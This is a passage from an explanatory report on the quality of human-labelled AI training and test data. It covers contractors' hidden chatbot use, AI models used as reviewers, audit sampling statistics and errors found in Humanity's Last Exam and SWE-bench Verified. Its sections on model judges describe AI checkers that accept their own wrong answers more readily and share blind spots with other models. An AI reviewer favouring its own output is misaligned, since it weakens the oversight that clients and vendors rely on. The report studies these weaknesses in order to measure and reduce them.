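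People don't reliably admit to using AI. In the 2023 experiment, 31 people left near-certain signs of AI use, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in parts of ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted it. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted using AI, even though the researchers had promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. A contractor who expects to be dismissed has much more reason to hide it. Disclosure can work only if the vendor pays as usual for items on which contractors declare AI use and gives clear examples of what it allows.

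A vendor could also build an approved tool into its own software and record what the model suggested and what the contractor changed. The client would then know which items the contractor had help with and could leave them out when it needs unaided judgement. However, people sometimes accept a machine's wrong suggestions, as the experts who labelled clinical text did. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment in which crowdworkers labelled conversations with a model's suggestions, also questions whether annotators who see such suggestions keep full control. The safest version is to have the contractor record a judgement before consulting the tool, so that the vendor has both the unaided judgement and the aided one.

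### Recording how people work

A record of keystrokes and pasting is better evidence of AI use than writing style, because it captures what the person did. Xu and Malkin flagged people who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who had pasted text as many times as there were open-ended questions. A looser rule would have flagged many innocent people. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something, and some of them may have been looking up a word or drafting their answer in another program.

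Some vendors already monitor contractors closely. Katya, the Mercor contractor whose story 科技迷M tells, had to agree to install monitoring software before she could start. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), by the European privacy group noyb, announced five complaints that the group filed against Scale AI under EU data-protection law on October 27, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) relays the details from Reuters. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow workers on Outlier and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside company.

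Scale rejected the allegations the next day and said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). Regulators had not found any wrongdoing by early November. Even if the practices turn out to be lawful, contributors' agreement means less if they would lose the work by refusing.

Much of this recording isn't needed to detect AI use. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users clicked the mouse about as often as everyone else, and switching between browser tabs was an unreliable sign. A vendor could log large pastes inside its own work page without monitoring the rest of the computer. It should tell contractors what it collects, delete the records once the client has accepted the data, and let an accused contractor see them. Logging only large pastes would miss some AI use that full screen recording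 would catch, but a client that can tolerate a few percent of wrong labels can probably tolerate that too.

### Supervised work

Supervising people in a room or on a video call gives the strongest assurance that they aren't using AI. This is impractical for ten thousand contractors in dozens of countries, but a vendor could do it for a sample. Suppose a writer gets 95% of planted items right at home but only 14 out of 20 in a supervised session with the usual reference works. Bad luck alone would produce a score that low about three times in 10,000. The writer may have been nervous, so they should get a second try before anyone draws conclusions. People also behave differently under observation. When Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot with 88 student volunteers, the students did not browse other websites during the survey, which online participants often do.

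Supervised sessions would be most useful for writers who produce a lot of work. If AI use is as concentrated among contractors as it was on Prolific, a few contractors account for most of it. Removing the top 5% of users there would have cut the share of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%.

### What to do about a suspicion

Many researchers penalize workers on weak evidence. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 17 rejected the submissions, 17 blocked workers and 7 withheld payment. Excluding a doubtful item from the data is easier to justify than penalizing the writer, because the client can replace the item and the writer still gets paid.

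The vendor should talk to a contractor about the work before dismissing them. If 5% of written answers are AI-written, the illustrative test will flag about 88 in every thousand. A ten-minute conversation about each flagged answer, with both people paid $50 an hour, would cost about $1,470, or 3% of the $50,000 cost of the thousand answers. Someone who wrote the warfarin answer should be able to explain which source they checked and why they recommended one painkiller over another. The reviewer can ask about this without revealing what raised the suspicion, and an honest writer gets a chance to show that they did the work.

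## Using AI models as reviewers

Vendors that forbid contractors to use AI often use it to check the contractors' work. A model can review every item, run at any hour, and probably answer more questions about drug interactions than most human reviewers can. But models tend to miss the mistakes that other models make, so an AI reviewer is weakest on the items that contractors secretly copied from a chatbot.

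### Where AI enters the tiers

The earliest check comes before a person sees the item. Toloka's *LLM QA* describes a program that tests each submission against one quality criterion at a time. The program can open web pages and run code, and it returns "pass", "fail" or "unable to verify". The contractor gets questions that hint at the problem instead of a correction. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which bankers built to test AI agents on investment banking tasks, used an AI review before every stage of human review. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a set of programming tasks, ran its cheapest checks first, so people read only what had passed the automatic ones.

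A model can also grade finished items. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes Archie, a system in which AI agents check every annotation and human experts handle the edge cases. For *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a project comparing news articles, a model graded crowdworkers' written explanations, which can't be checked by majority vote. Workers appealed fewer than 10% of rejections. The researchers take this as a sign that the checks worked, but some workers may have thought an appeal wasn't worth the effort.

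A model can also draft criticisms and leave a person to decide what to do with them. In *LifeVal* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday consumer tasks, one model attempted each task and a second classified its failures as faults of the rubric, the prompt, the software environment or the first model. The second model then proposed corrections for people to accept or reject. For *Xpertbench* (2026), models wrote the first draft of each rubric and experts reviewed it instead of writing their own. The experts may have overlooked criteria that the draft left out.

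Finally, a model can settle the items it is confident about and send the rest to people.

### OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment

The best-known study of AI criticism, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out faults in computer code.

To judge a critique, OpenAI's researchers needed code with known bugs. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI asked them to test each bug on a critic model and make sure the model missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated critiques of the code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT. For the evaluation, contractors compared four critiques of the same code at a time, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

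The human critics came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. The researchers also tested bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. A contractor had already found each of these bugs, yet contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

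Some contractors worked in teams with CriticGPT. They started from its comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The teams' critiques were more complete than those of people working alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques but more than those of people working alone.

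An early critic model's comments made no significant difference when contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming competition problem worked. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems. Models have improved greatly since, but clients still hire people mainly for work that models find difficult. McAleese and colleagues also assumed, but did not test, that catching more bugs in the data would produce a better model.

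### The answers rated "flawless"

The hundreds of errors in answers that OpenAI's trainers had called flawless come from the same study. The researchers ran a critic on a large set of these answers, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers that had been called flawless.

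It would be easy to conclude that the critic made people four times as good at finding errors. But the 24% is a share of the answers the critic flagged, while the 6% is a share of all the answers that a second contractor rated. To compare them, one needs to know how many answers the critic flagged, which McAleese and colleagues don't report. For 10,000 "flawless" answers, a second contractor working without critiques would mark down about 600. The critic's results could look like this:

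| Share of answers flagged | Answers to re-read | Serious problems confirmed | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 240 | 2.4% |
| 25% | 2,500 | 600 | 6% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1,200 | 12% |

If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, it led people to no more problems than rereading all the answers without it would have, but they had only a quarter as much to read, which would still be a useful saving. The contractors who confirmed the problems had also just read an argument that the problems were real, and some may have been too easily persuaded.

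A better test would have people rate both flagged and unflagged answers without knowing which are which. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) at least reports results for both groups for a statistical method that looks for wrong labels in AI tests. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

Using models to confirm the errors creates a different problem, because the measured error rate depends on how many models must agree. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) picked out 450 suspicious pairs from a public set of human preference ratings and asked models from three companies whether the human label was wrong. One model confirmed 191 errors (42%), but at least two models agreed on only 118 (26%), and all three on 38 (8%).

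### Invented faults

A critic that reports more problems finds more real ones but also reports more false ones. An undated post by Scale AI describes a system for checking answers to PhD-level problems. Two models solve the problem separately and debate it if they disagree with each other or with the contractor, and a third model gives a verdict. On one of Scale's own datasets, the system caught 82% of wrong answers, while a single model caught 23%. The system also flagged correct answers more often, by an average of 29 percentage points across the tests.

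Half the answers in those tests were wrong, which makes the trade-off look better than it would on ordinary data. If 90 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the system would catch 74 of them. Even if it flagged only 29% of the correct answers, it would raise 264 false alarms, so nearly four in five flags would be mistaken.

Scale reports that with this system in place, the share of items flagged in the final human review fell from 9% to 1%. Part of this large drop may be because reviewers looked less carefully at answers that had already passed an AI check. Scale also offered the system's advice to contractors while they worked. Only 15% of contractors used it, and 87% of those who did changed a wrong answer to a right one.

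OpenAI made the opposite choice for CriticGPT's successor, which reviews its programmers' code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, accepted that it would miss some bugs, because people stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. By their reasoning, a comment is worth showing if:

chance it is right × cost saved > cost of checking it + chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

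If a real finding saves $9, checking a comment costs $1.50, and a false alarm does $3 of harm on average, a comment should be at least 37.5% likely to be right.

The better choice for a vendor depends on what happens after a flag. A false alarm wastes a few minutes if the flag only sends the item to a careful second reader, but it raises the damage rate if the reviewer usually does what the model suggests. Toloka's checker was wrong in about a quarter of its "fail" verdicts on some 300 deliberately difficult submissions. Toloka considers this acceptable because a person looks at the item next.

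### When people defer to the model

Human reviewers tend to leave another person's answer unchanged, and they do much the same with a model's. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, measured how much this depends on what the reviewer sees. People from Prolific and a model with a search engine judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The model judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict.

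The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Sending only these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct answers than the model gave alone.

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. Compared with unaided people, those who saw the model's reasoning and verdict did much better when the verdict was right but worse when it was wrong, so they did not do significantly better overall. Those who saw only the search results and quotations the model had found did better when its verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

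As people in the same pool got more practice, their unaided accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence then stopped helping, and showing them the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help. A vendor that tests an AI assistant on new reviewers should therefore test it again once they have experience.

Avoiding deference to a model can lower reviewers' accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but did not raise it significantly when the model was wrong. Other people answered smaller questions that made up the task, without seeing the model's answers. Their gains did not show this imbalance, but on items the model got right, they scored 25.1 points lower than people who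 saw its answers.

On subjective questions, annotators who defer to a model can seem to do better work because they agree with each other more often. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 annotators marked the themes in quotations from community discussions. Without suggestions, a majority of five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed. When annotators could see GPT-4's labels, the majority chose 81–87% of them, and the annotators worked no faster. When the software highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38%.

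The researchers then used the labels to grade GPT-4. It scored 0.47 out of 1 against labels from people who worked unaided, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. When people saw the suggestions, the number of quotations they labeled as being about basing decisions on data rose from 4 to 19. Some of those extra labels may have been right, but a person's agreement with a model's label is poor evidence that the label is correct if the person saw it before choosing their own.

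Agreement scores can also rise because the model's labels replace those of people who disagree with it. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of car advertisements, removed two of its 44 annotators after comparing their labels with an AI's, and used the AI's labels for the 30 records they had labeled. Agreement between people and the AI then rose slightly, while agreement among the people stayed the same. A manual check showed that the two had misread the task, so removing them was fair, but the rise in agreement is weak evidence about the quality of the data.

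### Judging text like its own

Models are also too lenient towards their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had written each one. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. At those ratios, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept 50% to 79% of its own.

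*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger bias when the judge correctly identified its own output, so style may reveal the author even when the name is hidden. The same study also found the bias in grading with rubrics, so a good rubric doesn't eliminate it.

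A different model is usually a better checker than the model that did the work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were too ready to accept wrong solutions, both their own and those of related models from the same developer. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more errors one missed when checking the other. *ACT as Human* (2025), which used models to label images and text, got better results from a second model's criticism than from self-criticism.

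In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on advanced mathematics, three models were also better at spotting a weaker model's errors than those of stronger models, and the weakest of the three marked nearly everything correct. A contractor who copies from a model stronger than the vendor's checker is therefore especially hard to catch.

### Mistakes that models share

Using another company's model as a reviewer doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company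 shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

Part of this overlap may come from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and traced such agreement to flaws in the test. Such flaws can't explain most of the overlap, but they are a reason to check the answer key before attributing a shared answer to model error.

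Shared errors make panels of models much less useful than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly:

number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

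A panel of nine AI judges, with an average correlation of 0.39 between them, was as informative as about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote because it assumes independent errors. Using only one model from each family didn't help.

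Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth four to six votes on the same kinds of question. This comparison somewhat favours people, because other people's votes defined the right answers. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old. However, more accurate models shared more errors, which gives little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

For two models, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from that of correlation. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p and q, and r is the correlation between their errors:

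chance that both accept a false claim = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 in pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 in mixed pairs. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, this difference lowers the chance that both accept one from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing both error rates to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would lower it to 6.8%. In the data, mixed pairs did slightly better by one method of reading the models' verdicts and slightly worse by another. A vendor choosing a second model should therefore prioritize accuracy over a different model family.

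AI reviewers don't always catch human errors more easily than AI errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that automatic tests built mainly from AI-written code missed more bugs in human code than in AI code. The AI errors clustered around a few patterns, which the tests covered, while the human errors were more varied. Trębacz and colleagues found the reverse for OpenAI's code reviewer, which caught more of the known bugs in human-written code than in code written by a version of the same model. A vendor therefore has to measure which kind of error its AI reviewer misses more often on its own project.

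### What AI-written items do to the error rate

Suppose writers get 10% of items wrong, and the AI reviewer catches 70% of errors in human-written items but only 30% of errors in AI-written ones. For simplicity, it never spoils a correct item, and AI-written items are wrong just as often as human ones. If people write everything, 3% of items are still wrong after review. If half the items secretly come from a chatbot, the figure is:

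0.5 × 10% × 0.3 + 0.5 × 10% × 0.7 = 5%

In a thousand items, the reviewer would miss 50 errors instead of 30. In the vendor's own statistics, however, the writers would appear to have improved, because the reviewer would correct 50 errors instead of 70.

The increase depends on how common copying is and how accurate the chatbot is. If only 1% of items are AI-written, as on Prolific, the error rate after review is 3.04%, and the problem is hardly worth addressing. If the chatbot gets 4.3% of items wrong instead of 10%, its accuracy makes up for the reviewer's blind spot.

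Another AI reviewer would catch few of the 50 remaining errors. If its misses depend on the first reviewer's at the level nuclear safety analysts call "high dependence", it would miss about 40. A human reviewer who caught half of each kind of error would miss 25.

### Testing an AI reviewer before relying on it

The vendor should start with a sample of the project's own items and have specialists determine the correct answers without using AI or seeing the reviewer's verdicts. The errors in the sample should be natural, not inserted. The sample also needs items known to be AI-written, which the vendor can produce with the chatbots contractors are most likely to use.

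A hundred wrong items of each origin are enough to estimate a catch rate to within about nine points, and so to tell 70% from 30%. If 10% of items are wrong, finding 200 natural errors means checking about 2,000 items, which costs $18,000 at $9 each. The 1,800 correct items can be used to estimate the damage rate at no extra cost. A small project could start with a quarter as many items and accept less precise estimates.

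The vendor should calculate the rates separately for each kind of error. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models detected 70–94% of contradictions in a chain of reasoning but only 30–68% of missing steps. An average would not show this weakness, which matters most for rubrics.

Scale refines Archie's instructions by repeatedly testing them against a set of ideal examples, and requires Archie to match expert reviewers before deployment. That standard is sensible, but the final test should use items that weren't used to refine the instructions. As in a pilot of the guidelines, some of the test items should also be answered by people who haven't read the guidelines, in case the experts are following a mistaken rule.

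These rates determine when the AI's verdict can be used without human review. With a damage rate of 2%, the break-even error rate, below which the reviewer adds more errors than it removes, is 2.8% for human-written items and 6.3% for AI-written ones. If 5% of AI-written items arrive with errors, letting the reviewer change them would raise the rate to 5.4%, so its flags on such items should go to a person.

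Next, the vendor should test the reviewer together with the people who will use it. Half of them review a set of items with the AI's comments and half without, and the vendor compares their results on the items the AI got wrong. Suppose people working alone catch 60% of the errors the AI misses, but only 40% when they can see that it passed the item. If 10% of items are wrong and the AI catches 70% of those errors, deferring to the AI would raise the final error rate from 1.2% to 1.8%. Hiding the AI's verdict until the person has recorded their own should prevent most of that increase.

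An easy check that needs no answer key is to ask a model to judge a claim and its opposite separately, as Gorbett and colleagues do. A reviewer that accepts both "ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" and "ibuprofen is unsafe with warfarin" must be wrong about one of them. The check can't detect a model that is consistently wrong, so passing it is only weak evidence that a reviewer is accurate.

Once the reviewer is in use, people who can't see its verdict should still check some of the items it passes. In the example above, 200 passed items a week for four weeks would contain about 26 errors if people wrote everything, and about 42 if a chatbot wrote half. The vendor should repeat the full test whenever it changes the model or the guidelines.

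## Auditing the finished data

A vendor can test how well an AI reviewer works, but the client needs to know what share of the items it is buying are still wrong. The pipeline's records don't show this, because a reviewer who missed an error recorded an approval. The only way to find out is to have people answer some of the finished items again.

### Running the audit

The client should draw the sample itself, at random, after the last tier has finished. An earlier sample would include errors that later tiers fix, and would miss errors that they introduce. The client should not tell the vendor which items it chose until the vendor can no longer change them.

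Two people who haven't worked on the project then answer each item separately, without seeing the delivered answer or the reviewers' comments, because an auditor who can see the delivered answer is only adding another round of review. Long written answers can't be matched against each other, so for these each auditor should instead list the claims that matter and look them up.

If both auditors agree with the delivered answer, the item counts as correct. Otherwise a third person uses evidence to decide which answer is correct, which for the warfarin item would be a drug-interaction reference. This person sees the competing answers in random order, doesn't know which one the vendor delivered, and records the source they relied on. A majority vote would be quicker, but it would count correct items as errors when most people get the question wrong.

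The audit needs separate counts of items that break the guidelines and items that are factually wrong. A writer who chose answer A because of the mistaken rule about professionals did not break any guideline, so the rating would pass a compliance audit. Items that no evidence can settle belong in a separate group. If a sample of 300 has 21 wrong items and 30 unsettled ones, the sample's error rate is between 7% and 17%, and leaving out the 30 would hide most of the uncertainty.

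The audit is affordable on a large project. If 10% of two-way ratings are wrong and each auditor is right 95% of the time, about 56 of 300 items will need settling. At $9 per auditor's answer and $15 per settlement, the audit costs about $6,200, or 3% of the $200,000 price of 50,000 ratings at $4 each.

### How many items to check

When auditors find no errors, the client can ask how high the true rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of a clean sample:

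(1 − error rate)ⁿ = 0.05

If a sample of 300 items contains no errors, the client can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than 1.0%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items sampled. It rises to 3.0% for an error-free sample of 100 and 5.8% for one of 50.

If auditors find 30 errors in 300 items, the best estimate of the error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many items.

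The number of items an audit needs hardly depends on the size of the dataset, unless the sample is a large part of it. Contracts that require auditors to check a fixed percentage therefore make little sense, and it is better to fix the number. Five percent of a delivery of 1,000 items is 50, which is too few to be much use, while 5% of 100,000 is 5,000, which is probably more than the client needs.

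Small samples also make accept-or-reject rules unreliable. Safe RLHF accepted a batch if its researchers agreed with at least 90% of the sample. With a sample of 100 items, a batch with 12% wrong would pass a third of the time, and a batch with 8% wrong would fail 18% of the time. A vendor could exploit this by resubmitting failed batches unchanged. The batch with 12% wrong would pass within three tries 70% of the time, so vendors should record what they changed in a rejected batch, and reviewers should check a larger sample when it comes back.

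### Errors that come in clusters

The ranges above assume that errors are scattered at random, but one confused writer can get dozens of items wrong in the same way. Errors also cluster in topics where writers share a gap in knowledge, and on dates when a guideline was faulty or a deadline was close.

Take a project in which one writer in ten gets 39% of items wrong and the others get 7% wrong, so that the overall rate is about 10%. An auditor checks 30 items from each of ten writers. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten is a bad writer, in which case the audit will find about 7% wrong. There is a 26% chance of picking two or more, and then it will find about 13% or higher. Statisticians allow for this with a formula:

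effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of items checked, m is the number from each writer, and r is the correlation between errors in one writer's items, which is 0.1 in this project. The 300 items from ten writers give only as much information as about 77 items that each come from a different writer. Checking three items from each of 100 writers would take the same amount of reading but give as much information as 250 such items.

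The client should spread the sample across workers, topics and dates, and take extra items from any group that is small but risky. If 10% of a project is medical, a simple random sample of 300 will include only about 30 medical items. The client could check 150 medical items and 150 others instead. If 30% of the medical items and 3% of the others turn out wrong, weighting each group by its share of the project gives an overall error rate of 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 3%, or 5.7%. The unweighted rate would be 16.5%.

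Three items are too few to judge a writer by. If two of the three are wrong, the client should sample more of that writer's work before anyone acts on the result.

According to Manzini and colleagues, all the labels in xBD, a dataset of satellite images of buildings after disasters, got a basic check for obvious errors, and experts reviewed a random 4%. In a dataset of 100,000 labels, 4% is 4,000, enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within about one percentage point if the errors are independent of one another. But a single image can contain many buildings, all equally blurry and perhaps labelled by the same person, so errors can cluster. If the experts reviewed 100 whole images with 40 buildings in each, and r were again 0.1, the sample would be only as informative as about 816 independent labels, and the margin of error would roughly double.

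Expert review of a sample can also understate the error rate. If the experts started from the existing labels and caught only half of the wrong ones, as individual reviewers did in the aerial-imagery study, an apparent error rate of 5% would mean a true rate of 10%. Fixing the errors found in the sample would barely improve the data. If 10% of all labels were wrong and the experts fixed every error in the 4% they reviewed, the rate would fall to 9.6%. Such a sample is mainly useful for deciding whether to accept the data or send it back.

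### Correcting for the auditors' own mistakes

Auditors miss errors and raise false alarms. An auditor's sensitivity is the share of wrong items they flag, the same thing as a catch rate, and their specificity is the share of correct items they pass. If both are known, the client can correct the observed error rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

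If an auditor with 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 10% of items as wrong, the estimated true error rate is 0.08 / 0.68, or about 11.8%. At that rate, 1,000 items would include about 118 wrong ones. The auditor would flag about 82 of these, along with about 18 correct items. The table gives the corrected rate for auditors with 98% specificity.

| Observed rate | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 90% |
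|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 11.8% | 9.1% |

False alarms make up much of what an auditor flags when few items are wrong, so the observed error rate is too high. When many items are wrong, missed errors usually outnumber false alarms, and the observed rate is too low. Correcting the rate for these mistakes also widens the range of uncertainty. For the auditor who catches 70% of errors, an observed range of 7% to 14% becomes roughly 7.5% to 17.5%.

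An auditor with 98% specificity will wrongly flag about six of 300 correct items on average, and has only a 0.2% chance of flagging none. A report with no flags from a single auditor may mean that the auditor didn't read the items. Checking every flag against evidence removes most false alarms, so a clean result after that step is believable. But if the auditors catch only 70% of errors, a clean sample of 300 puts an upper limit of 1.4% on the true error rate, instead of 1%.

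The client can measure the auditors' sensitivity with planted errors or with real errors found in some other way, such as through a successful appeal. If the planted errors are too obvious, the measured sensitivity will be too high and the corrected error rate too low.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two auditors who check the same items separately also provide a way to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists use the method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Say one auditor finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second auditor found half of the first one's errors, and if they found half of all the errors, the total is 60:

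estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the auditors found 50 different errors, so about ten remain. The calculation should include only confirmed errors. Two auditors seldom raise the same false alarm, so unconfirmed flags would increase each auditor's count much more than the overlap and raise the estimate.

The estimate is too low if the auditors tend to miss the same errors. Suppose there are 100 errors, half easy and half hard, with the same 90% and 30% catch rates as in the earlier example. Each auditor finds 60 and they share 45, so the formula gives a total of 80. Together they have found 75 different errors, so they believe five are left when there are 25. Errors that neither auditor could find, such as those caused by a mistaken rule they both believe in, don't affect the calculation at all.

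Auditors with opposite strengths produce an estimate that is too high. If the second auditor found 30% of the easy errors and 90% of the hard ones, the two would have only 27 errors in common, and the formula would give 133. This is a much smaller problem than an estimate that is too low, since the pair would also have found 93 of the 100 errors. In most audits, though, the auditors have similar training, so the client should treat the estimate as a minimum.

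### Humanity's Last Exam

AI companies and their vendors rarely publish audits of training data. Test sets are easier to examine, and some went through several rounds of expert review before anyone outside checked them. These test sets are harder than most training data, so their error rates don't carry over directly, but reviews of training data probably fail in the same ways.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, organized by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Nature, 2026) describes the process. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for review. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews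 and suggested improvements. Organizers and experts then approved the best questions in a second round. The top 50 questions won $5,000 each, and the next 500 won $500 each.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, used one of its own agents and outside experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the main result in its title. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked how long a single-dose ampule of medicine stays usable after opening. The official answer was one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert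 read the pharmacy standard as allowing an hour for vials and requiring immediate use for ampules.

The organizers replied in a revision of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They reported an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% after two rounds of auditing, and about 18% in a separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions. They consider this normal for expert-level tests and point out that doctors often disagree about complex health questions. They also note that the 18% would have been 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, which is closer to what FutureHouse did. The difference in counting rules therefore accounts for most of the gap between 18% and 29%.

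The reply's point about the counting is fair, but its claim that disagreement is normal is less convincing. The Nature article says that each question has a "known solution that is unambiguous and easily verifiable". If experts disagree about nearly one in five answers in a subject, many of those questions don't meet that standard, whichever experts are right.

Two steps of the original review failed. The instructions excused reviewers from fully verifying a question's explanation if that would take more than five minutes, which must have been the case for most questions at this level. The earlier difficulty check also failed, in a way that is easier to overlook. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the check. If 4% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, almost all of those 2,800 would pass, and they would make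 up about 22% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers. The real share is unknown, and some attempts were probably repeats, but the check can easily turn a small error rate among drafts into a large one among the questions that reviewers see. A vendor who pays only for prompts that a model gets wrong runs the same risk.

FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its check, and the organizers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is the most thorough correction so far. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately, several models tried each question eight times, and Alibaba's experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For faulty questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently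 proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose between them or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, and each has a note on the kind of specialist who might settle it.

The faulty share of the exam may be lower than 73%, because many revisions may have concerned only the explanation, which accounts for ten of the project's 19 types of defect, and uncertain questions may be sound. The test scores give a rougher but more useful indication. Eight models scored an average of 7–10 points higher on the corrected exam, and 30–40 points higher on questions where the original question or answer had been wrong. If nearly all of the improvement came from those questions, they made up about a quarter of the exam.

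Zhai and colleagues treat the link between models' confidence and errors in the exam as evidence that their revisions were sound. This reasoning is partly circular, because the experts had used the models' answers to help decide what to revise. A mistake shared by most models could have entered the corrected answers, and those models would then have scored higher for making it.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

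SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. The model sees the existing code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which it published as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check of 138 problems from the benchmark that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any issue they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. The remaining flawed problems had other faults.

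In one problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a model that fixed the software correctly but named its function something else would fail. Another problem came from a code change that fixed three faults. The tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.

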